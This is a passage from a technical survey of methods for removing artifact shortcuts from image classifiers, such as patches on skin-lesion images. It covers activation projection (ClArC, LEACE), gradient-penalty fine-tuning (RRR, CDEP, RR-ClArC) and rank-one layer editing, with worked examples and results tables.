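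An empty group is worse, because group DRO can't penalise the shortcut whatever the weights. If no malignant training image has a patch, the rule "a patch means benign, otherwise look at the lesion" classifies every patched training image correctly. One has to fill the group first, by pasting patches onto malignant images or collecting more images of malignant lesions with patches.

Each additional yes-or-no artifact doubles the number of groups. The seven skin artifacts and two classes give 256 possible groups, or about 48 training images per group on average, and some groups are empty. Group DRO can still work with some splitting if there is enough data. Sagawa and colleagues ran it on CelebA with 64 groups, using lipstick as a stand-in for gender and adding four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with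 the exact groups and 37.8% for standard training. But CelebA has 162,770 training images, or about 2,500 per group on average.

Splitting hurts subsampling and DFR more, because they cut every group down to the size of the smallest. One way around this is to form four groups for each artifact separately, which gives 28 overlapping groups for the seven skin artifacts. Kirichenko and colleagues did something similar for online comments that mention any of eight kinds of identity, assigning each comment to the smallest group that contains it. Overlapping groups are larger, but retraining with them can miss a shortcut that depends on a combination of artifacts, such as a ruler together with ink.

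## Removing the artifact direction from a network's activations

Subtracting a direction from the activations can sometimes separate a neuron's response to a lesion from its response to a coloured patch, which last-layer retraining can't do. If a patch always raises the same neurons by the same amounts, one can subtract that pattern and keep what the lesion contributed to those neurons, without changing the network's weights. Delzer and Bender included this method in their comparison because it takes little computation.

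### Projecting the direction out

Anders and colleagues call their version projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC). In the formulas below, x stands for one layer's activations, not the image.

1. Record x for images of the affected class, some with the artifact and some without.
2. Estimate the artifact direction v from these activations, and scale it to length 1.
3. Average the activations of the clean images to get a reference point z.
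4. After that layer, replace x with h(x), and run the remaining layers as usual:

h(x) = (I − vvᵀ)x + vvᵀz

The matrix vvᵀ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along v, so the formula also reads

h(x) = x − (v·x − v·z)v

Every image ends up with the average clean image's component along v and keeps everything perpendicular to v. Because v has length 1, h(x + cv) = h(x) for any number c. An artifact that only shifts the activations along v therefore does not affect the later layers.

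The plain subtraction x − (v·x)v is the same operation with z = 0. It removes the artifact equally well, but it also shifts clean images whenever their average component along v isn't zero. A later formula in the same paper has a minus sign in front of vvᵀz, which would flip the sign of every image's resulting component along v. The version above follows from the derivation.

A linear classifier computes the score w·x + b. Putting h(x) in place of x gives

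w·h(x) + b = (w − (w·v)v)·x + b + (w·v)(v·z)

Projection just before the final layer is equivalent to editing that layer's weights and offset once. The new weights are w − (w·v)v, and the new offset is b + (w·v)(v·z). If the projection is applied at an earlier layer, it can't be replaced by such an edit because the remaining layers are not linear, but h(x + cv) = h(x) still holds.

Clean images pass through unchanged only if they don't vary along v. Anders and colleagues also call it a "strong assumption" that all other features lie perpendicular to v.

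### When the direction is slightly wrong

Suppose a classifier has weights w = (2, 3), where the first coordinate is the core feature and the second is the artifact. The true artifact direction is v = (0, 1). Then w·v = 3, and removing this direction gives the new weights (2, 3) − 3·(0, 1) = (2, 0). The classifier now ignores the artifact and uses the core feature as before.

Now suppose the estimate is (0.6, 0.8), which is 37 degrees off. Then w·v = 3.6, and the new weights are (2, 3) − 3.6·(0.6, 0.8) = (−0.16, 0.12). The artifact has only 4% of its former weight, so a test would show little reliance on it. But the core feature's weight has also shrunk, from 2 to −0.16, and now has the wrong sign.

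The damage depends on the direction of the error. If we add a third coordinate that the classifier ignores, then w = (2, 3, 0). An estimate of (0, 0.8, 0.6) is also 37 degrees off, but removing it changes the weights to (2, 1.08, −1.44). The core feature keeps its full weight, but the artifact keeps 36% of its weight and the classifier now uses an irrelevant coordinate.

Errors of this size are common. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) made pairs of images with and without an artifact and measured how a ResNet-18's activations changed within each pair. They computed the average cosine similarity between those changes and several fitted directions. A similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees.

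| How they fitted the direction | Green box, computer-generated birds | Light reflection, skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, paired images | 0.824 | 0.617 |
| Difference of averages, ordinary training images | 0.563 | 0.469 |
| Classifier weights, paired images | 0.101 | 0.343 |
| Classifier weights, ordinary training images | 0.042 | 0.328 |

Even the best direction for the reflection was about 52 degrees off on average. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because an artifact changes the activations differently in each image, so no single direction can match every change. The green box, for instance, sometimes hides the bird's beak. The low values for classifier weights matter more in practice, since Anders and colleagues used those weights in their experiments.

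### Adding the direction during fine-tuning

Projection leaves the later layers unchanged, so they can't learn to make more use of the core feature. They can with a version of A-ClArC, the pasting method, that works on activations. It adds the artifact direction to the activations of images from every class instead of pasting the artifact into the images. The formula is the same as for projection, except that z is now the average activation of images with the artifact. In their experiments, Anders and colleagues applied this to each image with a probability of 50%, mixing the activations and the direction in equal parts.

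Anders and colleagues froze the layers before the insertion point and fine-tuned only the later ones, because earlier layers that could change might start to encode the artifact along a different direction. Suppose fine-tuning has given the later layers the weights (2, 0), so that the old direction (0, 1) no longer affects the score. If the earlier layers then change so that the artifact adds (0.6, 0.8) to the activations instead, it raises the score by 1.2 and restores the shortcut. Such a change would lower the training loss, because the real artifact still appears in only one class. Anders and colleagues did not test what happens without freezing.

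They ran the method on VGG16 at the input, at layer 4 and at layer 10, using the same 100 ImageNet classes as for pasting. At every layer, accuracy on ordinary images matched that of a control network with the same amount of extra training. When they added the direction to all validation images, the repaired network did far better than the control for all four artifacts they tried.

The best layer was the input for the cutting pattern on jigsaw puzzles, which has a simple form in pixels, and layer 10 for the mannequin heads that wear the shawls in the class "stole". At its best layer, each repaired network was almost as accurate with the direction added as without it.

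This test adds the same direction that the network has learned to ignore, so it can't show whether that direction represents the artifact. Anders and colleagues therefore also compared relevance maps. The repaired networks relied less on the jigsaw pattern, on a grey border around mountain bikes and on the mannequin heads. For a coloured pattern on ocarinas (small wind instruments), the repair did not remove relevance from the whole pattern, probably because the direction did not capture it well.

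### Projection on ImageNet, skin lesions and faces

Anders and colleagues tested projection by adding the artifact direction to the activations and checking whether projecting it out restored the original outputs. For ImageNet, the table gives average class scores, each divided by the image's largest absolute score. For the other two datasets, it gives average probabilities.

| Dataset and layer | Output | Original | Direction added | Added, then projected out |
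|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, mannequin head, layer 4 | Correct class | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| | "Stole" | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| ISIC 2019, coloured patch, layer 4 | Correct class | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| | Benign mole | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Adience, shirt collar, layer 10 | Female | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| | Male | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.40 |

The recovery in the last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because projecting out v cancels any added multiple of v, whatever v represents. At the input layer on ISIC, for example, adding the direction lowered the average probability of "benign mole" from 0.51 to 0.00, so the direction didn't represent a feature of benign moles. Projecting it out still brought the probability back to 0.54.

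The last column is more useful for judging how projection affects ordinary images. On ImageNet, projection changed the average scores of unedited images by at most 0.03, but in the face dataset it lowered the average probability of "male" by 11 percentage points.

Judged by relevance maps, the best layer for projection on ImageNet again depended on the artifact. Projection at layer 4 worked better for artifacts with a fixed position, such as a border, and projection at layer 10 worked better for mannequin heads and bare torsos. In the class "stole", every image with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue shawl, so the direction captured the shawl as well as the corners. At layer 10, projection mainly reduced the relevance of the shawl, which is the core feature.

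The skin-lesion classifier had an accuracy of 82.15% before the repair. At layer 10, adding the patch direction cut the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.11, and projecting the direction out restored that probability about as well as at layer 4. In three example images, projection at layer 10 shifted relevance from the patch to the mole, whereas at layer 4 it often reduced the relevance of both. Unlike Nauta and colleagues, Anders and colleagues did not paste patches onto malignant lesions, so it is unclear how many wrong diagnoses the projection would prevent.

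On Adience, a collection of face photographs, the classifier was 94% accurate but used shirt collars as a sign of "male". Anders and colleagues fitted the direction on photographs of men only, because few of the women wore collars. The direction also picked up uncovered ears. On photographs of women, it identified collars less precisely, and projection did not reliably reduce the collars' relevance. In one photograph, the direction seems to have matched long hair instead of a collar.

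Projection at layer 10 corrected 8.4% of the misclassified men and 3.1% of the misclassified women. It also introduced errors on 0.4% of the men and 0.9% of the women the classifier had previously classified correctly. Overall accuracy fell because the classifier had started with far more correct answers than errors. A drop in accuracy alone would be acceptable for a repair, but part of this drop probably came from removing useful features along with the collar.

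### Projecting only when the artifact is present

Projection applies the same correction to every image, including the many without an artifact. A feature can also be an artifact for one class and a core feature for another. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises horses by the striped hurdles they jump over. Projecting out the hurdle direction may also remove stripes, which the classifier needs to tell zebras from horses.

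Their reactive compensation (R-ClArC) first runs the network normally and decides which artifacts, if any, to remove from that image. If there are none, the prediction stands. Otherwise, the later layers run again on the projected activations. Bareeva and colleagues tested two conditions for projecting:

- The predicted class is one that the artifact is known to favour.
- A separate detector finds the artifact in the image.

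They also suggest projecting only when a relevance map shows that the artifact influenced the prediction, or when an expert asks for it.

An image may contain several artifacts. With their directions as the columns of a matrix V, the projection becomes

h(x) = x − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(x − z)

where z is the average over images with none of these artifacts. The inverse accounts for directions that overlap. Subtracting each component separately would remove the shared part twice.

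Bareeva and colleagues tested the method on computer-generated bird images and on ISIC 2019, with three kinds of network. In one bird dataset, they added a green box to a third of the images of one species and relabelled those images as the other species, which forced the network to rely on the box. In another, they added background objects to half the images of one of ten species. The ISIC 2019 skin images had real patches, pen marks and reflections. They report that reactive compensation kept reliance on the artifacts low while doing less harm than projecting every image.

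Removing the direction only when a detector finds the artifact benefits images without the artifact. In the example with the direction (0.6, 0.8), these clean images would keep the original weights (2, 3), but images with the artifact would still get (−0.16, 0.12). The shortcut stays in place whenever the detector misses an artifact, and a clean image is still damaged if the detector flags it by mistake.

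Ordinary projection guarantees that an image gets the same score with and without an artifact that lies exactly along v. Reactive compensation also loses this guarantee, because it projects only the version with the artifact. For example, if the weights are (2, 3), the correct direction v is (0, 1), and a clean image's second coordinate is 0.5 above the clean average, that difference adds 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 points to the image's score. Adding the artifact triggers the projection, which removes those 1.5 points. The change in score is small only if clean images vary little along v.

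### Closed-form erasure and what it leaves behind

LEACE is a closed-form method for linear concept erasure, and researchers also use it to ablate concepts in language models. Wang and Lu describe it as a transformation that prevents linear classifiers from recovering a concept while distorting the activations as little as possible. An older method, INLP, trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects out its direction, and repeats this with a new classifier.

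For a yes-or-no artifact, let d be the average activation with the artifact minus the average without it, μ the average over all images, and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. LEACE then computes

h(x) = x − [u·(x − μ) / (u·d)] d, with u = Σ⁻¹d

The vector u points in the same direction as the weights of a least-squares classifier that detects the artifact. LEACE thus uses these weights to measure how much of the artifact an image contains, and subtracts that amount along the difference of averages. P-ClArC uses a single vector for both measuring and subtracting.

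In the example of two neurons and overall brightness, the artifact raises neuron 1 by one unit, and brightness moves both neurons equally. Here d = (1, 0) and u is proportional to (1, −1). Projecting out d sets neuron 1 to a constant, which discards its brightness information. LEACE keeps that information because it subtracts only the part of neuron 1 that brightness doesn't explain.

After LEACE, images with and without the artifact have the same average activation. A linear classifier trained with a standard loss to detect the artifact can then do no better than giving every image the same score. P-ClArC also makes the averages equal if v is exactly the difference between them, but generally not if v comes from classifier weights.

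Neither method solves the problem of correlated features. When fitted on both classes of the hypothetical radiographs, they still remove much of the evidence for pneumonia along with the hospital marker. Bareeva and colleagues cite earlier theoretical and experimental work showing that INLP can likewise remove features needed for the task.

A network can still use an artifact that no linear classifier can detect. Suppose the artifact raises a neuron by one unit in half the affected images and lowers it by one unit in the other half. The average doesn't change, so LEACE has nothing to remove. But if the next layer has one neuron that responds to positive values and another that responds to negative ones, their sum still reveals the artifact. According to Wang and Lu, a cue can also survive linear erasure if it is spread over units that the method does not edit, or if later computations have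 already used it.

### How deep a correction can go

Wang and Lu's *Inference Dynamics* measures how long a cue's effect can still be undone at the place where the cue entered the network. The cues are backgrounds in Waterbirds, and backgrounds and nearby objects in UrbanCars. For each image, Wang and Lu made a second version that kept the bird or car but removed the nearby object or replaced the background with one of the opposite type. They kept only pairs in which this change lowered the score of the originally predicted class by at least 0.5.

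They then replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the second version, one layer at a time, and computed two numbers for each layer:

- *Locality* is the share of the total difference between the two versions' activations that lies within the cue's original location.
- *Withdrawability* is the change in the class score caused by the replacement, divided by the change caused by editing the image itself. A value of 1 means that the replacement undoes the cue's whole effect.

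Locality usually fell before withdrawability, so for a while the difference had spread across the image, but replacing the activations at the original location still undid most of the effect. Wang and Lu call it "lock-in" when withdrawability stays at or below 0.2 for three layers in a row.

To test whether lock-in matters for repairs, they trained a small network to reconstruct the cue-free activations from the surrounding ones. They compared its best results before and after lock-in. In the table, a depth of 0 is the first layer tested and 1 is the last.

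| Dataset and network | Pairs with lock-in | Median depth of lock-in | Worst-group accuracy, best layer before | Worst-group accuracy, best layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 | 94.1% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds, vision transformer | 93.1% | 0.57 | 95.0% | 86.4% |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 | 77.5% | 71.4% |
| UrbanCars, vision transformer | 89.4% | 0.62 | 79.4% | 72.4% |

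This comparison somewhat favours early layers. Wang and Lu picked the best layer for each image knowing the correct answer, and there are usually more layers to pick from before lock-in than after it. Comparing single layers avoids this bias. The repaired prediction was correct for 94.1% of images one layer before lock-in, 91.8% at lock-in and 89.2% one layer after.

Enlarging the replaced region also made lock-in occur deeper in the network, but did not prevent it. Using random backgrounds instead of ones of the opposite type changed the lock-in depth by a median of 0.11, and images that locked in early with one kind of background tended to lock in early with the other.

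On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, correcting every image at a middle depth worked better than correcting very early or late. The unrepaired classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 74.6%. Correction raised this to 87.6% at a depth of 0.10, 90.3% at 0.50 and 81.9% at 0.92, and the best single layer reached 90.6%. Wang and Lu's full method, Evidence Reset, uses another small network to choose a layer for each image, or to leave the image alone, and reached 93.1%.

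Evidence Reset needs a mask of the cue for every image it corrects, even after training. When the masks missed 40% of the cue's area, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 14.7 points. When the masks were 40% too large, accuracy fell by only 4.5 points, so masking too much is safer than masking too little.

These depths don't carry over directly to P-ClArC or LEACE. Wang and Lu replaced activations at one location, whereas a projection can remove a direction wherever it occurs in the image, including places the cue has spread to. They also studied backgrounds and objects, not watermarks or rulers. But a late projection has a related weakness, because by then the network may have turned the artifact into evidence for a class, and that evidence no longer lies along the artifact direction. An early projection can fail because a complex artifact, such as the mannequin heads, has no single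 direction there yet. Finding the best layer therefore requires trying several and testing each on images with the real artifact inserted, since adding v to the activations would make almost any layer look good.

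## Fine-tuning with a penalty on reliance on the artifact

Unlike projection, fine-tuning with a penalty lets the later layers learn to make more use of the core feature. It keeps the training images and labels the same but adds a term to the loss:

L(θ) = classification loss + λ · R(θ)

R measures how much the predictions depend on the artifact, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The methods differ mainly in how they define R.

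### Three measures of reliance

Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) uses input gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as one changes each pixel slightly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, square the gradients inside a mask of the artifact and add them up:

R = Σ_n Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk )²

Here x_nd is pixel d of image n, A_nd is 1 if the artifact covers that pixel and 0 otherwise, and p_nk is the predicted probability of class k. An image without a mask adds nothing to R, so one can start with masks for only some images. The method shrinks gradients on the artifact instead of enlarging them on the core feature because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients on the core feature should be.

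Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a grey square in a random corner. The square's shade depended on the digit in training but was random in the test set. A small network scored 55% without the penalty. With the penalty, it scored 96%, as it did on ordinary digits.

Contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), which Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Interpretations are Useful*, penalises a contribution instead of a gradient. It splits the class scores g(x) into two parts, working forward through the layers:

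g(x) = β(x) + γ(x)

β is the contribution of a chosen group of pixels, and γ is everything else. If the pixels in S show the artifact, their contribution should be zero, so the penalty is

R = Σ_i ‖β(x_i,S)‖₁

where the bars stand for the sum of absolute values. RRR has to compute the gradient of a gradient, which more than doubles the memory needed. CDEP needs only slightly more memory than standard training.

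Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) applies the penalty to activations. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024), in *From Hope to Safety*, take the activations a of one layer, an artifact direction h and the remaining layers F, which turn a into class scores:

R = ( ∇_a [m·F(a)] · h )²

The penalty is the squared rate at which the scores change as one adds a little of the artifact direction. The vector m has one entry per class and determines which scores count. As with A-ClArC on activations, the layers up to a must stay frozen.

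If every entry of m is 1, the artifact's effects on different classes can cancel. For example, if it raises one class's score by 2 and lowers another's by 2, the penalty is zero. Dreyer and colleagues therefore set each entry randomly to +1 or −1 for each image. The penalty in this example is then 0 half the time and 16 half the time, so its average is 8, the sum of the two squared effects.

### Artifacts without a location, and single classes

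RRR and CDEP can handle a ruler that appears in different places if each image has its own mask. For a colour cast, the mask would cover the whole image, so RRR would penalise reliance on the lesion as well as the cast. RR-ClArC needs only a direction and works for both kinds of artifact. CDEP can partly avoid the problem with colour casts by penalising the contributions of individual pixels, so that only combinations of pixels can count. This approach made a digit classifier rely on shape instead of colour (Rieger et al.).

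RR-ClArC can also be limited to one class by setting that class's entry in m to 1 and the others to 0. Dreyer and colleagues added a timestamp to ImageNet photographs of tench, a kind of fish, and penalised only the "tench" score's reliance on it. Accuracy stayed the same on classes such as "digital clock" and "scoreboard", which the model recognises using similar shapes. Accuracy on these classes fell when they projected the timestamp direction out (P-ClArC) or added the timestamp to images of every class (A-ClArC). RRR also preserved accuracy on these classes when applied only to the tench score. CDEP computes a separate contribution for each class, so it could probably be limited in the same way.

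### Early comparisons

Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP on ISIC skin lesion images with coloured patches. On test images without patches, the AUC was 0.87 for standard training, 0.88 for training without the patched images and 0.89 for CDEP. RRR reached only 0.75, but memory limits forced them to train it with small batches and try few settings. They did not paste patches onto malignant lesions, so these small gains don't show how often a patch would still make the classifier miss a cancer.

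In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) inserted artifacts into test images to compare RRR, CDEP and the two ClArC methods on skin lesions and on hand X-rays used to estimate children's age. In one experiment, they added a short text to 10% of the melanoma training images, then fine-tuned only the last dense layers of each network for ten epochs. Each cell in the table gives the share of relevance that fell on the text, followed by the accuracy when every test image had the text.

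| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 76.3% / 19.1% | 37.6% / 35.6% | 63.9% / 30.2% |
| RRR | 12.0% / 32.4% | 16.9% / 75.7% | 24.6% / 65.9% |
| CDEP | 78.4% / 18.9% | 22.2% / 59.4% | Not tested |
| P-ClArC | 76.1% / 19.1% | 33.6% / 34.4% | 62.5% / 29.8% |
| A-ClArC | 75.5% / 21.0% | 38.4% / 45.3% | 65.6% / 79.4% |

On the original test images, the unrepaired networks scored between 87% and 91%, and RRR lowered their scores by at most 4.7 points. Pahde and colleagues used a modified RRR that penalises the proportion of the gradient that falls on the artifact instead of the gradient's size there, because raw gradients varied too much. They suspect that the text was such a strong cue in VGG16 that changing the last layers could not overcome it.

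Gains were much smaller for real band-aids. RRR raised VGG16's accuracy on images with inserted band-aids from 71.5% to 74.4%, and no method raised accuracy by more than a percentage point on the other two networks. Part of the remaining loss may come from band-aids covering the lesion.

Dreyer and colleagues later compared RR-ClArC with RRR and the other ClArC methods on four artifacts. Two had no specific location in the image: a brightness change in hand X-rays and a nearly invisible message hidden in the pixel values of skin images. The others were the timestamp and the shirt collars in CelebA, which the network used as a sign that hair was not blond. The table gives VGG16's accuracy on clean images, then on images with the artifact.

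| Method | X-rays, brightness | Skin, hidden message | ImageNet, timestamp | CelebA, collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 78.8% / 49.8% | 76.2% / 34.9% | 68.7% / 43.5% | 93.7% / 82.8% |
| RRR | 78.8% / 49.8% | 76.7% / 42.8% | 68.6% / 49.6% | 93.7% / 91.2% |
| P-ClArC | 78.9% / 77.4% | 75.1% / 49.0% | 68.3% / 62.6% | 56.6% / 60.8% |
| A-ClArC | 77.8% / 69.0% | 75.2% / 49.5% | 67.7% / 60.9% | 93.0% / 90.4% |
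| RR-ClArC | 78.8% / 77.7% | 74.3% / 57.0% | 68.5% / 62.6% | 93.6% / 92.6% |

RR-ClArC had the highest or joint highest accuracy on images with the artifact in all 12 combinations of dataset and network. It increased VGG16's training time by about 20%, compared with 73% for RRR. Clean accuracy sometimes fell by more than the table shows. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 78.7% on clean skin images and from 96.6% to 92.0% on CelebA. The result also depended on a good estimate of h, for which Pattern-CAVs worked better than classifier weights.

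### A harmless map with the same predictions

A network can reduce these penalties without giving up the shortcut. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) showed that fine-tuning can radically change a network's relevance maps while lowering its ImageNet accuracy by only about 1 to 2%. A penalty on the map could unintentionally have the same effect.

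For example, suppose a watermark with opacity t adds 3t² − 2t³ to the "carton" score. The slope is 6t(1 − t), which is zero at t = 0 and t = 1. If every training image has either no watermark or a fully opaque one, a gradient penalty is zero even though adding the watermark raises the score by one point. RR-ClArC has the same weakness because it also measures a slope at the training images.

The *Reveal to Revise* results show that the text's share of relevance can be a poor guide to accuracy on images with the text. In VGG16, RRR cut that share from 76.3% to 12.0%, but the network still misclassified two thirds of those images. In EfficientNet-B0, A-ClArC slightly increased the share, yet accuracy on those images rose from 30.2% to 79.4%. Someone choosing a repair for EfficientNet-B0 from the relevance maps would have picked the wrong one.

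The remedy is to test the network on images with the artifact inserted, which measures the artifact's whole effect, however the network computes it. If the fine-tuned network passes this test, the penalty is useful even if its relevance map doesn't accurately show what the network relies on.

Better maps don't reliably go with better predictions in other studies either. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks with expert-drawn masks. The masks helped when the test images differed from the training images, but how well a method corrected the maps was not strongly linked to how well the network generalised.

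Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) found a similar gap in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch, a type of background or a colour cast. Penalties on the gradient map raised the share of relevance on the clothing by up to 14 points on average, but accuracy on images with randomised shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points. When they used the same masks to make extra training copies that showed only the clothing, that accuracy rose by up to 4.8 points.

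Dembinsky and colleagues also tested the networks on images that showed only the clothing or only the shortcut. Training on the masked copies made the networks rely more on the clothing, most clearly when the shortcut was a patch or a strongly correlated background. It worked less well for the colour cast, which also tints the clothing. If an artifact can be masked, the mask may be more useful for editing the training images than for penalising a map. Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ by accuracy on the randomised test images, which probably makes all the methods look better than they are. But they tried no λ above 1, even when the unweighted penalty was only a hundredth of the classification loss. Larger values might have changed the predictions more, though they report that the maps had already stopped changing.

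### Penalising the whole neighbourhood

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address the weakness of a slope measured at one point. With a mask M, they penalise the largest gradient over all changes ξ to the masked pixels up to a size ε:

R = max over ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε of ‖M ⊙ ∇_x f(x + M ⊙ ξ)‖

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. In the watermark example, a large enough ε would extend the range to t = 0.5, where the slope is 1.5, so the penalty would apply to the shortcut. If the gradient on the masked pixels never exceeds δ, a change of size ε to those pixels can move the score by at most δ · ε.

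Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network. Ghitu and colleagues estimate it by random sampling or by a search, or they compute an upper bound. Only the upper bound gives a guarantee. On Decoy MNIST, worst-group accuracy was 22.4% for standard training, 85.4% for RRR and 94.7% with the upper bound. On ISIC, the same three methods reached 51.7%, 63.0% and 71.5%, while random sampling reached 78.2%. The ISIC results varied a lot between runs, so it is uncertain whether random sampling is better than the upper bound there.

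The upper bound also needed fewer masks than RRR. As Ghitu and colleagues removed masks from Decoy MNIST, RRR's worst-group accuracy fell quickly, while the upper bound's held up until no masks were left. They report no upper-bound result for their ImageNet test, so it is unclear whether the guarantee is practical for larger images.

### Penalties that don't know the shortcut

*Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) studies penalties on a model's weights rather than on relevance maps. Its basic model is a linear layer that takes known genuine features, unknown genuine features and shortcuts as input. The common L1 penalty (the sum of absolute weights) and L2 penalty (the sum of squared weights) leave the known features alone but can't distinguish the unknown genuine features from shortcuts.

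In tests on artificial data, these penalties worked when the shortcut correlated only with known features. They failed when it correlated with unknown features or was a noisy copy of the label. To see why, suppose the label is u₁ + u₂, where both features are genuine but unknown, and the shortcut s equals u₁ + u₂ in the training data. Using the genuine features takes two weights of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2, while using the shortcut takes one weight of 1, for a penalty of 1. Minimizing the L1 penalty therefore selects the shortcut. Minimizing the L2 penalty puts a weight of 1/3 on each genuine feature and 2/3 on the shortcut.

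Hong and colleagues state in a proposition that L2 never increases the shortcut's weight, but this example contradicts it. If s also contains a trace of noise, training without a penalty gives s a weight of zero, and a small L2 penalty can raise that weight to nearly 2/3. L2 also sometimes increased reliance on the shortcut in their own experiments.

A penalty that weights each feature by its estimated causal effect succeeded on the artificial data, but Hong and colleagues had set the shortcut's effect to 0.001 and every other effect to 1, which in effect specified which feature was the shortcut. That is reasonable once someone has identified an artifact, and it favours a targeted penalty over a general one. Penalising the first-layer weights of a neural network failed even when the shortcut correlated only with known features.

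### Choosing λ

The right value of λ depends on the units of R. In *Reveal to Revise*, the best values ranged from 100 to 5,000 for RRR and from 1 to 100 for CDEP. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two terms of the loss are about equal, and found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference. For example, if the classification loss is 0.3 and R is 0.0003, λ should be about 1,000. This rule comes from training networks from scratch, and is only a rough starting point for fine-tuning because a network that already fits its training data has a very small classification loss.

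Using the shortcut raises accuracy on ordinary validation images, so it is safer to try values of λ in steps of ten and measure accuracy on validation images with and without the artifact. If λ is too small, inserting the artifact still changes many predictions. Dreyer and colleagues found that as λ increases, accuracy on images with the artifact rises and then falls. Ross and colleagues report that setting λ far too high reduces the network to random guessing.

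Too large a penalty can also make the network insensitive to the whole image. Ghitu and colleagues found this with RRR on ISIC, where the gradients were small on the lesion as well as on the masked area. Average accuracy over the groups was 72.5%, compared with 82.0% for standard training, although accuracy on the worst group improved.

With RR-ClArC, a large λ can reverse the shortcut if the estimated direction is slightly wrong. Suppose the artifact's true direction is (0, 1), the estimate is (0.6, 0.8), and the layers after it are linear. A very strong penalty allows only weights perpendicular to the estimate, which are multiples of (4, −3). If the core feature's weight stays at 2, the artifact's weight becomes −1.5. R is then zero, but adding the artifact lowers the class score it used to raise.

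## Editing decision rules and switching off units

Fine-tuning with a penalty changes many weights to remove one shortcut. Changing only the part of the network that handles the artifact may be enough, if that part can be found. Two ways to do this are to rewrite what a single layer does with the artifact and to switch off the units (neurons or similar components) that respond to it.

### Rewriting a rule with one example

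Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, treat a layer as a memory. A linear layer with weights W turns an input vector k, the key, into an output vector v = Wk, the value. Suppose a note with the word "iPod" produces the key k*, and a blank note produces the value v*. The repair then needs new weights W′ with W′k* = v*, so that the later layers receive the same activations as if the note were blank. The method takes four steps:

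1. Make two versions of one image, one with the artifact and one with a harmless replacement in its place.
2. Run the version with the artifact up to the chosen layer, and record the keys k*.
3. Run the other version through that layer as well, and record the values v*.
4. Find the vector Λ that brings the layer's outputs for the keys k* as close as possible to v*, with the new weights

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ

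Here d is the main direction of the keys k*, and C is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys of ordinary images. The added matrix is a single column times a single row, so the change is rank-one. The method doesn't use class labels.

C limits the side effects on common images. Suppose keys have two coordinates, C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and the artifact's key k* is (1, 1). In a linear layer, the edit that maps k* exactly to the value v* also changes the output for every other key k, by a fraction (k·C⁻¹k*) / (k*·C⁻¹k*) of the full correction. For a common key such as (1, 0), that fraction is 1% instead of the 50% it would be without C. But for a rare concept with the key (0, 1), it is 99%, because rare keys contribute little to C.

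To test the method, Santurkar and colleagues photographed six household objects, including a teapot and a wine bottle, with a handwritten "iPod" note attached. A CLIP model classified the objects as iPods, but recognised them when the note was blank. An edit based on one pair of images corrected all of these errors, whether the pair used a photograph of the teapot with its note or a picture of a can opener with the typed word pasted on. Fine-tuning on the same example corrected most of the errors, but the model then misclassified other images as teapots and became worse at recognising real iPods. The test covered only six objects and one word, which is too few to show how the edit affects other text.

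They also edited VGG16 to treat snowy roads as ordinary roads. One composite picture of a police van was enough to reduce errors on several other kinds of vehicle in snow. The edit could harm classes that depend on snow, such as "ski". On the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow, accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1%, a net loss of three images.

In a larger test with artificially changed textures, editing with three example pairs from one class often corrected more than 20% of the errors in other classes. Fine-tuning usually caused more errors in those classes than it fixed. Editing's effect on other classes is useful for removing artifacts, since a watermark can mislead the classifier on images of any class.

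How well an edit works depends on which layer it changes. A ResNet adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, so information can bypass an edit inside the block. Santurkar and colleagues therefore edit only the last layer of a block and count the added input as part of that layer's output. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) argues that always editing the same layer limits what a rank-one change can repair. It also notes that shortcuts are convenient to edit because the network already produces the right activations on clean images, and the edit only has to make images with the artifact produce them too.

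Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) report in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* that changing just one weight matched or beat other methods. They treat the images in a class that contain the misleading cue as a hidden subclass, then remove that subclass to whatever degree the user chooses.

### Units that serve several concepts

Pruning needs no replacement value. It involves comparing each unit's activations on images with and without the artifact, then setting the units whose activations differ most to zero for every image. Bykov and colleagues did this for watermarks.

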